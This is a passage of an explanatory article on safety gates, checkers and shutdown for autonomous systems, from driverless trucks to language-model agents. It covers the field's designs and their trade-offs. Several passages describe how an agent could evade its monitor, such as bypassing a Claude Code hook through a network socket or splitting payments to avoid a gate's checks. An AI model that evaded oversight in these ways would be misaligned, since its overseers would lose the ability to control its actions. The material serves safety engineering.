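# Blocking unsafe actions in autonomous systems: prevention as a separate duty, its cost, and shutdown gates for systems of systems

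## What it means to shut off an agent's output

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions with little or no human direction. Examples include driverless trucks, some aircraft, factory robots and software agents built on language models. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, defines an AI agent as an AI that can plan towards goals, carry out multi-step tasks and interact with its environment, for example by creating files or acting on the web, "with little to no human oversight".

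Developers can make an autonomous system safer by improving the way it chooses actions, through better sensors, training or testing. They can also add a gate, a part that keeps some of the chosen actions from having any effect. The gate sits on the output channel, the path through which the agent's decisions take effect as commands to motors and brakes, messages over a network, or tool calls (requests to other software). Shutting off an agent's output means closing the gate, for one action or for all of them. The agent may continue sensing and deciding while the gate is closed.

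### From decision to effect

In a driverless truck that runs on Autoware, an open-source driving platform, a planning component uses sensor data about the road to work out a trajectory. According to Autoware's *Control component design*, another component then turns the trajectory into a command with target values for the steering angle and its rate of change, and for velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). The command goes to the vehicle command gate, which selects one command source from the trajectory follower, an outside operator and the emergency system. The brakes or wheels respond only after an adapter converts the selected command into pedal and steering values for the particular vehicle.

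The gate also checks command values. The documentation for Autoware's *vehicle_cmd_gate* module describes a final guard that enforces absolute limits, such as a maximum steering rate, just before the command leaves the software. The guard is not meant to smooth the ride, so if it is often active, the upstream control module may need tuning.

A software agent that pays a company's bills might read an invoice, look up the supplier and decide to pay. The decision takes the form of a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a payment tool and gives the payee, the account and the amount. No money moves until other software reads this text and runs the tool, which contacts the bank to make the payment. A gate belongs between the finished text and the running of the tool. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a gate at this point. Users can write a check, known as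 a hook, which Anthropic says runs after the model has filled in the details of a call and before the software processes it.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the arrangement in general form. A primary controller, which may be a human pilot or a neural network, produces a desired input *u*<sub>des</sub>. The gate takes *u*<sub>des</sub> and the system's current state *x* and produces *u*<sub>act</sub>, the input the machine actually receives. It must keep the system within its safety limits and, as far as those limits allow, keep *u*<sub>act</sub> close to *u*<sub>des</sub>. The gate does not depend on how the controller works inside, so engineers can change the controller without verifying the gate again.

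All of this assumes complete mediation, meaning that every action with an outside effect passes through the gate. In practice, this condition is easy to violate. Anthropic notes that in Claude Code, a hook that watches for shell commands does not run when the agent opens a watch on a network socket, and that if a hook relies on a disconnected server, the agent's call goes ahead anyway. Anthropic therefore advises users to enforce hard rules through the product's permission system. Autoware's gate has the opposite default and will not start unless it receives a regular signal from the external emergency-stop module.

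### Allow, hold, block, replace

A gate can allow a doubtful action, hold it until a person or another program decides, block it, or replace it with a different one. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, the manual for a widely used agent library, describes software that supports all four responses. The developer lists which tools need review. In the manual's example, the agent can read data freely but must pause before writing a file or running a database command. The software saves the agent's state during the pause, and a reviewer then approves, edits or rejects the request. A company using the bill-paying agent might allow small payments to known suppliers, hold large ones for a bookkeeper, block a duplicate, and correct a mistyped account number before the money goes out.

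The message an agent receives after a reviewer intervenes affects its next step. If the reviewer rejects a call, the model receives an error message with the reason. If the reviewer edits the call, the model receives a note that a different call ran and that it should not repeat its own. Even so, a large edit may lead the model to rethink its approach and run the tool several times. LangChain also has a "respond" option, which returns the reviewer's message as if the tool had succeeded, and the manual warns against using it for refusals. A bill-paying agent that mistook a refusal for a success could mark an unpaid invoice as paid.

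On a moving truck there is less room to choose. Driving commands arrive in a continuous stream, and under the interface rules that Autoware publishes, the vehicle makes an emergency stop if they do not arrive often enough for its current speed. Holding the stream while a person thinks would therefore end in much the same way as blocking it. Replacement fits better. The same rules cut any value beyond a physical limit down to that limit, and a newer gate from Autoware can generate a stop command of its own and select it in place of the planner's. Hobbs and colleagues write the simplest replacement of this sort as

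*u*<sub>act</sub> = max(−1, min(1, *u*<sub>des</sub>))

for an input with limits of −1 and 1. A request for 0.4 passes unchanged, and a request for 1.7 becomes 1.

### One action, the whole channel, or the agent itself

Blocking a single action does not stop the rest of the agent's work. In Anthropic's worked example, a hook blocks a command to delete a directory and its contents, and the software shows the model the reason. The agent then continues its task and can try something else, including another way to delete the same directory.

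Cutting an agent's output channel stops all its actions at once. An earlier design for the Autoware gate, described in TIER IV's *Vehicle Cmd Gate*, blocks all driving commands by default until it receives a command to engage, though the planner may still be computing them. The engage command is an example of release, the decision that lets a held or stopped system act again.

Switching off the agent's computation is a different measure, and it can leave effects already under way. If an operator kills the bill-paying program a second after the bank has accepted a payment, the payment stands. Anything with momentum also keeps moving, so Schneider Electric's instructions for its industrial drives tell users to keep people out of a machine's working area while its axes coast down. Kodiak, a maker of driverless trucks, demonstrated the problem on a highway. The Drive's *This Driverless Semi-Truck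 Parks Itself If Systems Fail* recounts how an occupant cut a cable to simulate the loss of the main computer while the truck was travelling at 65 miles per hour. The truck stayed under control because a separate computer runs the steering and brakes. Duvallet explains in *Fallback*, the company's own account, that the planner prepares a stopping manoeuvre in advance for this second computer to execute when a fault appears. Without the second computer, the truck would keep moving with nothing steering it if the main computer stopped sending commands.

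### Silent, operational and safe

Engineers classify systems by what they do after a fault, but do not use the terms uniformly. A fail-silent system produces either correct output or no output. A fail-operational system continues to provide a needed function, though definitions differ on how much of that function must remain. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) reserve "fail-operational" for systems that keep at least their nominal performance, and call a system that continues safely at a lower level "fail-degraded". They also quote a looser definition by the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz, under which a minimal level of service is enough.

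A safe state is a state whose risk is acceptable and in which the system can remain. Whether a state is safe depends on the whole machine and its surroundings, so it cannot be judged from one component alone. Stolte and colleagues give the example of an electronic steering system in which two motors, A and B, share the work of turning the wheels. If a fault stops motor A from applying torque, the outcome depends on how much torque motor B can supply. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if B can supply all the torque the vehicle needs, and fail-degraded if B can supply less than that but still enough to drive safely. If B cannot supply even that much, the vehicle is unsafe.

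Stolte and colleagues stop using the term "fail-silent". One reason is that when a system must run continuously, its sudden inactivity also carries information, so it can hardly have no output. Schmid (2021) argues that highly automated vehicles need fail-operational control because shutting off their output does not bring them to a safe state. By contrast, when an office payment agent stops producing output, the money usually stays where it was, which may be safe unless a payment was due that day.

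When an automated road vehicle cannot continue its trip, it goes to a minimal risk condition, a stable and usually stopped state. FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023), an entry in a European taxonomy of automated driving, shows that the form of this state depends on the situation. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder, slow gently and turn on its hazard lights, while a low-speed city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might stop where it is. The condition reduces risk but does not necessarily make it acceptable. Stolte and colleagues found that draft and published standards disagree on this point, with one equating the minimal risk condition with a safe state and another separating the two. They favor the separation because a vehicle can stop somewhere that is still too dangerous. Other road users may also have to react to the stopped vehicle,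 and this difficulty grows in a system of systems, a set of independently built or operated systems that produce a joint result.

### Three kinds of stop

Makers of industrial machines had to define "stop" long before software agents existed. The standard IEC 60204-1, on the electrical equipment of machines, has three stop categories, which differ in what happens to the power. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* sets them out for robot arms.

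| Category | Power to the actuators | Motion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off at once | Uncontrolled stop |
| 1 | On until the machine stands still, then off | Controlled stop |
| 2 | On throughout | Controlled stop, then standstill under power |

A category 0 stop is the most drastic kind, and it gives up control over how the machine comes to rest. Each joint of the robot brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its programmed path, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. In a category 1 stop the arm stays on the path, but the control system has to keep working until the motion ends, so this stop doesn't help if the control system itself has failed. Universal Robots therefore uses category 0 for faults in the safety-related parts of the control system.

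Category 2 keeps the machine ready to move again. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor manufacturer wenglor, rules it out as a response to danger and limits it to changes of operating mode. ABB's *Safety manual for robot* states that emergency and protective stops on ABB robots can be category 0 or 1. According to wording reproduced by Schneider Electric, the choice of category depends on a risk assessment and on what the machine has to do.

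### How a gate can be wrong

Before anyone can count a gate's errors, they need to know which actions are unsafe, and that is harder than checking whether something has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, so it breaks no rule against collisions, but no available action can save it. They therefore separate the states that satisfy the safety rule now from the smaller set of states in which the system can go on satisfying it. For a car at distance *d* from the wall, with speed *v* towards it and a maximum deceleration of *a*, the smaller set is

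*v*² ≤ 2*ad*.

Suppose a truck travels at 65 miles per hour, about 29 metres per second, and can brake at 3 metres per second squared. It must start braking about 140 metres before an obstacle to stop in time. A command to hold speed is harmless at 200 metres but unsafe at 140, and a gate that first intervenes at 100 metres is too late to prevent a collision.

A gate can make two kinds of error. It makes a false block when it stops an action that would have been safe, and it misses an unsafe action when it lets one through. Hobbs and colleagues treat the corresponding errors of a safety monitor, false alarms and missed detections, as the Type I and Type II errors of statistics. A gate's permissiveness is the share of safe actions it allows. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposed payments are fraudulent. If a gate blocks 8 of the fraudulent payments and 33 of the honest ones, it has made 33 false blocks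 and missed 2 unsafe actions, and its permissiveness is 957 out of 990, or about 97%. A payment that goes through after waiting for a reviewer is not a false block, though the delay may still cause problems.

A gate can catch every unsafe action by blocking everything, which gives it a permissiveness of zero, or it can have perfect permissiveness by allowing everything and catching nothing. The right balance depends on the job. Hobbs and colleagues contrast lift doors with Auto GCAS, a system on F-16 fighters that takes over and pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. For lift doors, the error to avoid is failing to notice a person in the way, and a false block matters less because passengers can usually take the stairs. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. They would then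 lose its protection, so in that case false blocks can lead to the accidents the gate was meant to prevent.

### Three views of the gate's job

One view is that keeping unsafe actions from taking effect is a separate safety duty, and that it belongs to a checker, a part that evaluates each action independently of the doer that proposes it. Another view is that the system should be left to act, because interruptions have their own drawbacks and dangers, and the effort is better spent on improving what the system does. A third view is that an unsafe action should be replaced with a safe one, often from a fallback controller, a simpler and trusted controller that takes over when the main one is blocked.

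## The case for prevention as a separate duty

The main reason to treat prevention as a separate duty is that a system can do its task well even when nothing is in place to stop an unsafe action. For example, a company could run its bill-paying agent for a year, see it pay every invoice correctly, and never find out that the gate meant to block bad payments had been left disconnected.

A duty is separate from the task if it can fail while the task goes well, if it needs its own evidence, and if another component or party can take it on. Shutting off an agent's output appears to meet all three conditions. The year of correct payments is good evidence of how the agent handles ordinary invoices, but not that the gate would stop a fraudulent one. The company would have to test that by sending fraudulent test payments to the gate and counting how many get through. It could also buy the gate from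 another supplier or have its bank operate it.

A gate needs an owner and a test record even if it closes only once in ten years. The case for making prevention a separate duty does not imply that gates should close often.

### Bus guardians

Designers of aircraft and car electronics gave this duty to a separate part long before driverless trucks existed. In a car with electronic brakes, small computers at the pedal and the wheels exchange messages over a shared line, or bus. Each computer and its connection to the bus form a node. Rushby (2001), in *Bus Architectures For Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, describes a fault called the "babbling idiot", in which a broken node transmits constantly and disrupts the whole bus. A fault in even a minor node can therefore block the brake messages.

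Time-triggered networks make this fault easier to contain because they fix in advance when each node may transmit. A bus guardian sits between a node and the bus, with its own clock and its own copy of the schedule, and lets the node transmit only during its slot. If the node that owns the fourth slot transmits in the seventh, its guardian keeps the message off the bus. The guardian needs no information about why the node is transmitting or whether the message is correct. On a network where nodes transmit whenever something happens, a guardian has no schedule to check against, and Rushby considers it difficult to build one.

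Kopetz and Bauer report in *The Time-Triggered Architecture* that deliberately introducing faults into an early prototype of their network showed the need for an independent guardian. In their design, the guardian cuts the physical transmission path when a node tries to send a message outside its time slot.

A brake node can calculate the right force for its wheel and still transmit out of turn, so testing its calculations is not enough. In *Modular Formal Analysis of the Central Guardian in the Time-Triggered Architecture*, Pfeifer and von Henke analyse the guardian as an independent component that turns arbitrary node failures into failures the network protocol can handle. The protocol needs the guardian because of its own assumptions about faults, which they call "rather optimistic".

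How separate the guardian should be depends partly on cost. According to Kopetz and Bauer, it should ideally have its own clock and power supply and sit at a distance from the node, so that one accident cannot destroy both. With two separate guardians for every node, a ten-node network would need 30 chip packages. To save money, the builders of the prototype put the guardians on the same chip as the node. The guardians also relied on the node's controller for a signal marking the start of each frame, which Rushby says compromised their independence somewhat.

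Kopetz and Bauer accept the shared chip for applications that have a safe state, because the network can detect when its fault assumptions no longer hold and then put the application in that state. For fail-operational applications, they recommend moving the guardians into two central hubs through which all messages pass. Ten nodes and two hubs need only 12 packages, and the guardians are fully separate from the nodes.

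A guardian can also be faulty. Rushby warns that a guardian that cleans up a node's electrical signal as well as checking its timing could make matters worse if it broke. He therefore considers such guardians sensible only when there are independent ones on at least two copies of the network.

The guardian's task is unusually easy because engineers set the timetable before the system runs. But a guardian that checks only timing does not block a node that sends the wrong brake force in its own slot. Checking a driverless car's driving is much harder because nobody can write a timetable of safe actions for it.

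### Doers, checkers and the command-override error

In a doer and checker design, engineers build the checker to a high safety standard, while the doer can use machine learning and be updated often. This saves a great deal of work. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) puts the cost of NASA's flight software at over $1,000 per line, compared with $10 to $50 for conventional software. Mathematical proof takes even more work. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system core of about 10,000 lines, wrote about 200,000 lines of proof over 25 to 30 person-years.

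Road testing the doer cannot easily replace a separate checker. Jackson and colleagues cite an estimate that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles to show, with 95% confidence, a lower fatality rate than human-driven cars, and they add that any change to the code invalidates the statistics. The evidence for a separate checker remains valid when the doer's code changes. The Boeing 777 is an older example of this arrangement, in which a complex controller flies the aircraft and a second controller, based on the control laws of the 747, keeps it within the limits of the earlier design.

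The arrangement fails if the doer can overrule the checker. *Command Override Anti-Pattern for autonomous system safety* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) describes how designers make this mistake without noticing. The designers build a driving computer and a separate safety layer, but develop only the safety layer rigorously. The safety layer takes over if the driving computer reports a failed self-test or stops sending its heartbeat, a regular signal that it is running. Otherwise the driving computer's commands take precedence. The design therefore depends on the driving computer being fail-silent, although the designers haven't built it to the standard needed to support that claim.

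A heartbeat signal does not guarantee that a computer will stop sending commands when it fails. In an example from Koopman and colleagues, a timer in the driving computer generates the heartbeat and keeps generating it after much of the driving software has crashed or begun to give wrong results. The safety layer therefore treats the computer as healthy while unsafe commands go to the wheels. A steady heartbeat shows only that the part producing it still works, although a missing one does show that something is wrong.

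Self-tests have a similar weakness, since the fault may also have damaged the test. Even a correct pass shows only that the doer works as designed, and the design may be unsafe. Kopetz and Bauer describe a car with a computer at each wheel. One computer has a broken outgoing link, so it can receive messages but not send them. It detects no fault and keeps braking, while the other three treat it as failed and redistribute the braking force. A node on such a network therefore has to follow the group's agreed list of working nodes rather than its own assessment of its health.

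Some systems achieve fail-silence, but they need more than a self-test. Rushby describes paired units that compare results and go offline if they disagree. Even then, the designers must show that the comparison can detect every kind of fault, or build the rest of the system to tolerate at least one undetected fault.

Designers also add an override deliberately when a cautious checker keeps stopping actions that the doer has classed as safe. The override lets the doer send a message that the action is safe, but a malfunctioning doer can send the same message.

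Koopman and colleagues propose a thought experiment to find such mistakes. It assumes that the doer, including any sensors and actuators not classed as safety-related, has complete knowledge of the design and tries to cause the worst possible harm. If the doer could succeed, it is safety-relevant, and engineers must build it to a correspondingly high standard. Anyone who argues that the harmful case is unlikely needs strong evidence.

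The test also applies to software agents. In Claude Code, a malicious agent could use a network socket to get around a hook that watches only shell commands, so a company that relies on the hook alone is still trusting the agent. The test also identifies checkers that cover only some dangers. If a checker detects collisions but not excessive speed on a bend, safety on the bend depends on the doer.

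### Who handles which danger

Designers who give the checker its own duty must decide what it has to catch. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes how this was done for a self-driving vehicle at KTH, a technical university in Stockholm. The nominal channel drives the vehicle and handles ordinary traffic dangers, including other drivers' mistakes. A simpler supervisor watches for critical errors in the nominal channel.

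| Source of danger | Nominal channel | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Other road users and surroundings | Detects it | No duty |
| Faults in brakes, steering or other vehicle parts | Detects them | No duty |
| Hardware or design faults in the nominal channel | Checks itself | Detects them through safety limits |
| Hardware or design faults in the supervisor | Notices when its "live" signal stops | Checks itself |
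| Faults common to both | No duty while driving | No duty while driving |
| Limits of what either channel can perceive or do | Undecided | Undecided |

The supervisor has two parts. One decides whether to remove the nominal channel from control, and the other keeps a simple safe manoeuvre ready and drives the vehicle after the switch. Removing the nominal channel is thus a separate job even from replacing it. The vehicle needs both parts because, as Törngren and colleagues note, simply stopping could be risky in a tunnel or the left lane of a highway.

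To decide when to switch, the KTH design compares an estimated risk with a limit. Let *R*(*m*, Δ*t*) be the estimated risk over the next Δ*t* seconds, given the observed surroundings *m*. If

*R*(*m*, Δ*t*) ≥ *R*<sub>max</sub>

because another car has swerved, the nominal channel should carry out its own safety manoeuvre. The supervisor takes over if the nominal channel fails to do so, or if an internal check fails during the manoeuvre. It also takes over when the vehicle enters an unsafe situation that the nominal channel should have avoided, since this points to an undetected error. Everything rests on the risk estimate, and Törngren and colleagues say that formulating safety limits to cover all relevant dangers is a major difficulty.

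They leave open who should handle a perception error, such as a working camera system failing to recognise a pedestrian. A supervisor with simpler and more cautious perception might catch some of these errors, but could also react to obstacles that don't exist.

The University of Illinois paper *Verifiable Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* starts from the problem that, in conventional driving software, responsibility for reaching a destination and for avoiding collisions is "diffused throughout the system". For example, a neural network may identify in one step that an object exists and what kind of object it is. Avoiding a collision requires only knowing that the object exists, but confusion about whether it is a bicycle or a pedestrian can make the software lose track of it altogether.

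*Synergistic Redundancy* (Bansal, Yu and colleagues, 2022) therefore splits the software into a mission layer and a safety layer. The mission layer does all the driving and may use neural networks. The safety layer contains only software that engineers can analyse logically and verify. It must be able to reach a safe state, but it doesn't have to be able to complete the trip. Each of its algorithms comes with a list of what it can do, what it guarantees, and the conditions under which the guarantee holds. Other software in the layer monitors those conditions and responds if they fail. The two layers can run on different hardware, on separate groups of processor cores, or under software that isolates them, so that a software crash in one doesn't affect the other.

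The Illinois group tested the design in simulation, with Baidu's Apollo driving software as the mission layer and a conventional obstacle-detection algorithm in the safety layer. The combined system behaved predictably within the algorithm's stated limits. The test covered only one kind of failure, a missed obstacle ahead. Bansal and colleagues present this narrow scope as an advantage because developers can add protection against one fault at a time. Under Koopman and colleagues' reasoning, though, the mission layer remains safety-relevant for every danger the safety layer does not yet cover.

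Robots that run on foundation models, large neural networks trained for a wide range of uses, add dangers that a collision check cannot catch. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot arm placing a soft toy on a hot stove, which it can do without hitting anything or exceeding any joint limit. Their design has two gates. A decision gate screens the robot's plan and sends it back for replanning if it is inappropriate, as the plan to put the toy on the stove would be. An action gate then checks the motor commands and can apply a last-resort filter so that only physically safe ones go ahead. This would prevent the arm from hitting a person while carrying out an acceptable plan.

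Kim and colleagues also consider the opposing view that developers should train safety into the model itself. They grant that training can greatly improve a model's behavior, but point out that it leaves no barrier between a mistaken decision and the motors. This is a good argument for having a gate, but little evidence of how well any particular gate works. They acknowledge that checkers built from language models can also hallucinate or be manipulated. If the same image misleads both the robot's planner and the model that reviews its plan, the review adds little protection.

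### How much independence is worth

The benefit of a separate checker depends heavily on whether it fails at the same moments as the doer. Suppose the doer proposes an unsafe action once in every 1,000 actions, and the gate misses 1 in 100 of these. If the two errors are independent, the share of actions that are unsafe and still take effect is

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000,

or 10 in a million.

Now suppose that a tenth of the doer's errors have a cause that also blinds the gate, such as glare on a camera that both use. The gate misses all of those errors and 1 in 100 of the rest, so the share becomes

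1/1,000 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.000109,

or 109 in a million, which is about 11 times as many. If *p* is the doer's error rate, *m* the gate's ordinary miss rate and *b* the fraction of the doer's errors that also blind the gate, the general formula is

*p* × [*b* + (1 − *b*)*m*].

In this example, cutting the gate's ordinary miss rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 lowers the total only from 109 to about 101 in a million. Halving the fraction of shared failures to a twentieth lowers it to about 60. An engineer with a limited budget would therefore do better to give the gate its own camera than to refine its software.

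Separate hardware removes some shared causes of failure. Rushby says that true independence generally requires different power supplies and physical and electrical isolation. But his analysis covers only physical faults. Designers have to rule out design errors by other means, and most of the worrying errors in a machine-learning system come from its design or training. Bansal and colleagues note that replication does not protect against a fault in an algorithm that all the copies use. For example, two copies of a neural network on separate computers may both fail to recognise the same pedestrian.

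The checker therefore needs to work differently from the doer as well as run on different hardware. Törngren and colleagues give their supervisor extra sensors and favor using algorithms based on explicit models in it. Even so, neither channel can be relied on to notice failures common to both on the road, so their design relies on good engineering practice to address these failures before the vehicle drives. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, expect engineers to look for common causes of failure throughout development, in the whole system and in its parts.

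The fraction of shared failures isn't visible in a design drawing, and it may be hard to estimate from tests if both parts rarely fail. The multiplication also assumes that the doer's errors are roughly random with respect to the gate's weak points. A doer that searches for weak points breaks this assumption. If an agent learns that the gate never examines payments split into small amounts, it can send all its bad payments that way, and the average miss rate of 1 in 100 no longer applies.

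### Simple checkers and permissive checkers

An independent checker should be simple enough to verify, but a simpler checker tends to be less permissive. Koopman and colleagues describe a safety layer that keeps a wide margin around obstacles because that is easy to calculate. The vehicle then takes longer routes and may be unable to enter a narrow alley that it could safely fit through. To let the vehicle in, engineers need a more precise checker, which means more software to build to the highest standard. Designers who make the command-override error, letting the doer overrule the checker, often do so to avoid this work.

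Jackson and colleagues describe the trade-off in terms of three properties a checker should have. It should be verifiable (small and simple enough for formal proof or exhaustive testing), tolerant (intervening only when necessary) and sensitive (protecting the vehicle in a wide range of typical conditions). They argue that a conventional checker for a driverless car cannot have all three.

For example, a lidar sensor measures distance by bouncing laser light off objects, and snowflakes reflect the light too. To ignore snow, a simple checker might brake only if more than 10% of the reflections come from close by, but it could then miss a motorcycle that fills less than that much of the view. If engineers lower the threshold to catch motorcycles, the car may brake for snow on an empty road. Software that can tell snow from motorcycles would solve both problems, but it may be too complicated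 to verify.

Existing systems lack one property or another. Automatic emergency braking is useful but may act too late to prevent a crash, so Jackson and colleagues do not count it as sensitive. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for checking a car's driving decisions, can be tolerant and sensitive, but it relies on the car's full perception software, which is hard to verify.

In Certified Control, a design proposed by Jackson and colleagues, the doer submits a certificate with each proposed action. The certificate contains sensor readings that support the action and, if needed, an interpretation of them. The sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the doer can choose which ones to submit but cannot alter or invent them. The checker then decides whether the evidence is sufficient. This leaves the hard part of the work to the doer, since finding a solution is often much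 harder than checking one, as with a route through a maze.

To drive straight ahead in snow, for example, the doer selects lidar readings that reached well down the road and leaves out reflections from snowflakes. Each remaining reading is physical evidence that the line between the sensor and the point where the light bounced back is clear. If these lines cover the path densely enough, no obstacle above a certain size can fit between them. If the doer mistakes a motorcycle for snow and leaves out its reflections, there will be a gap where the motorcycle is. The checker can reject the certificate without identifying what is in the gap, so the complicated snow filter never has to be verified.

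The same idea could work for the bill-paying agent, which might have to attach a purchase order signed by the buyer and a delivery note signed by the warehouse. The gate would verify the signatures and compare the amounts, and would not need to read the invoice or judge whether it is plausible.

Jackson and colleagues intend the certificate to resist even a malicious doer, as Koopman and colleagues' thought experiment requires. But the sensors, actuators and checker must still be trusted. A signature shows that a reading came from the lidar unit, not that the unit measured correctly. The group applied the design to lidar on a race car and formally verified it. When they published, they had not yet formally verified lane-following, which relies on camera images.

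Certified Control also creates a new source of false blocks. If the doer cannot assemble a certificate for a safe action, Certified Control blocks it, so permissiveness depends partly on how well the doer produces evidence. Bansal and colleagues raise this point and add that the check comes late, after the doer has finished planning. Their safety layer runs alongside the mission layer and can report a missed obstacle earlier. They concede, however, that their layer may intervene over a perception fault that would not have affected the planned action, whereas Certified Control blocks an action only if the action itself lacks support.

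### Where standards and law place the duty

Safety standards have long separated prevention from a machine's ordinary work. According to Törngren and colleagues, most of the relevant standards focus on identifying hazards, the risks they pose and ways to remove or reduce them. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, calls the means of reducing a particular risk a safety function. In a chemical plant, for example, one controller may regulate a tank's temperature while a separate system performs the safety function of shutting off the heating if the tank gets too hot. The safety function has its own specification and is given one of four safety integrity levels, which limits how often it may fail.

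The standard also requires engineers to treat the ordinary controller as safety-related if it is not sufficiently independent of the safety system. Koopman and colleagues reach the same conclusion about a doer that can defeat its checker.

ISO 13850 covers the emergency stop on machines, usually a red button that a person presses. The stop must be available at all times and override the machine's other functions. Designers must use it to complement guards and other safety measures, not to replace them. A worker may not see the danger or reach the button in time. The emergency stop is therefore a duty separate from those measures.

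The EU's AI Act treats the power to stop a system as part of human oversight. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate, overseers must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The provider builds some oversight measures into the system and identifies others for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to carry out.

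These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the EU had moved the start dates for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. Cars and aircraft come under their own EU laws, so Article 14 does not apply to them directly. Article 14 also does not require an automatic checker for every action. A provider could comply with a well-designed stop button and a competent person to press it, but that person would be too slow for an agent that makes hundreds of payments a minute.

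The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus gives the most explicit division of duties for software agents. It sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents, with contributions from AI companies, governments and universities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). Runtime assurance, interruptibility and human oversight are three separate principles for the operation of an agent, while testing before deployment comes under other headings. A developer who has tested an agent thoroughly would therefore still have to provide a way to interrupt it.

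The document is not binding, and Bengio and colleagues say that some of the practices behind the principles are much more mature than others. They divide responsibility among developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source projects, because none of them can make an agent safe alone. If a company rents its bill-paying agent, one firm may supply the model and another the software that runs the tool calls, while a cloud provider controls the servers. Each could stop the agent in a different way, and the company has to establish which of them is responsible for the payment gate.

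## The case for letting the system act

After a company decides who runs its payment gate, it must decide how often the gate should close. On the second view of the gate's job, it should close rarely. People who hold this view can accept some gates, but they think anyone who wants to interrupt the system should have to show that doing so makes things safer.

### What the gate doesn't know

An agent often has more information about a situation than the gate that checks its actions. Suppose a supplier changes banks. The bill-paying agent has read the supplier's letter, found the contract and confirmed the change with the person who signed it. The gate receives only the finished tool call, which contains a familiar payee and an unfamiliar account number. That combination is a common sign of fraud, so the gate blocks a safe payment. The company could send the letter to the gate as well, but then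 the gate would have to evaluate letters and would no longer be simple enough to verify easily.

A gate that enforced the ordinary traffic code would also block a driverless car from obeying a police officer who waves it through a red light or into a lane it would not normally use. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Stopping Fails* that human drivers handle these situations by recognising uniforms, gestures, flashing lights and barricades.

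They also list situations that driverless cars handled badly. One car drove away from police officers who had stopped it, and others drove through emergency scenes and into fallen power lines. Extra information is a reason to trust the doer only if the doer uses it well.

### The consequences of not acting

Blocking an action can also cause harm. If a gate blocks a payment, the supplier may stop delivering. In Austin, Texas, a driverless car stopped in the road near the scene of a shooting that killed three people and sent 14 to hospital. According to Tandon and colleagues, it obstructed an emergency medical vehicle until first responders manually steered it out of the way. The car hit nobody, so a safety record that counted only collisions would not include the incident.

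Harm from a blocked action is also harder to trace than harm from an allowed one. If the bill-paying agent sends money to a fraudster, the payment log shows what happened, but if the gate blocks a legitimate payment and a factory runs out of parts three weeks later, perhaps nobody will connect the two. A company that investigates only losses from allowed actions will tighten the gate after each one, and it will have no figures showing when the gate has become too strict.

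The case for letting the system act is much weaker when a delay does little harm. A company can usually make a blocked payment the next morning, but it may never recover a fraudulent one.

### Guards of unknown strength

Developers often call the gates and filters on AI systems "guardrails". *AI Guardrails* (2024), a University of York white paper, questions whether this is too simple a way to think about controlling risk. It looks to safety engineering for more specific and detailed methods, especially for general-purpose AI, meaning models with many uses.

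A real guardrail has a known strength. Manufacturers crash vehicles of a given weight into it at a given speed and angle, so highway engineers know roughly what it will hold. A developer who adds a filter to a software agent may have no comparable figure, and it takes a lot of testing to get one. Suppose a gate blocks every one of *n* unsafe test actions. The highest miss rate *m* that is still consistent with this result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

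(1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05,

which gives *m* of about 3/*n*. After 30 perfect tests, the gate might still miss almost one unsafe action in ten. To claim fewer than one miss in 1,000, the developer needs about 3,000 perfect tests. Even then the claim holds only if the tests resemble the unsafe actions that the agent will really propose, and for a general-purpose model nobody can list those in advance.

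A gate of unknown strength can leave people worse off than no gate if it encourages them to take more risk. For example, a company might limit its agent to payments of $1,000, then install a gate that it believes will catch 99% of bad payments and raise the limit to $50,000. It expects to lose at most $500 on average (1% of $50,000) for each bad payment the agent proposes. If the gate catches only half of them, the average loss could reach $25,000, compared with at most $1,000 under the old limit without a gate.

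All this is a good reason to test gates and rely on them cautiously, but it doesn't show that a developer should leave them out. The doer's reliability can be just as hard to measure, as the estimate of 275 million miles of road testing showed.

### Less motion, less risk

A gate can also create a danger by stopping a machine in the wrong place. Most of the evidence for this comes from driverless cars, because their designers have long treated stopping as the cautious choice. Their minimal risk condition, for example, is usually a stop.

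Tandon and colleagues trace this approach to an assumption that a vehicle which moves less is less likely to have an accident. This holds for collisions the vehicle causes, since a stationary car can't drive into anyone and a moving car's energy grows with the square of its speed. If heavy snow blinds the sensors on an empty road, the car should stop and wait.

Stopping becomes dangerous when everything else keeps moving. If a car travels at speed *v* in traffic moving at a higher speed *u*, the severity of a collision from behind depends on (*u* − *v*)², which is largest when the car is standing still.

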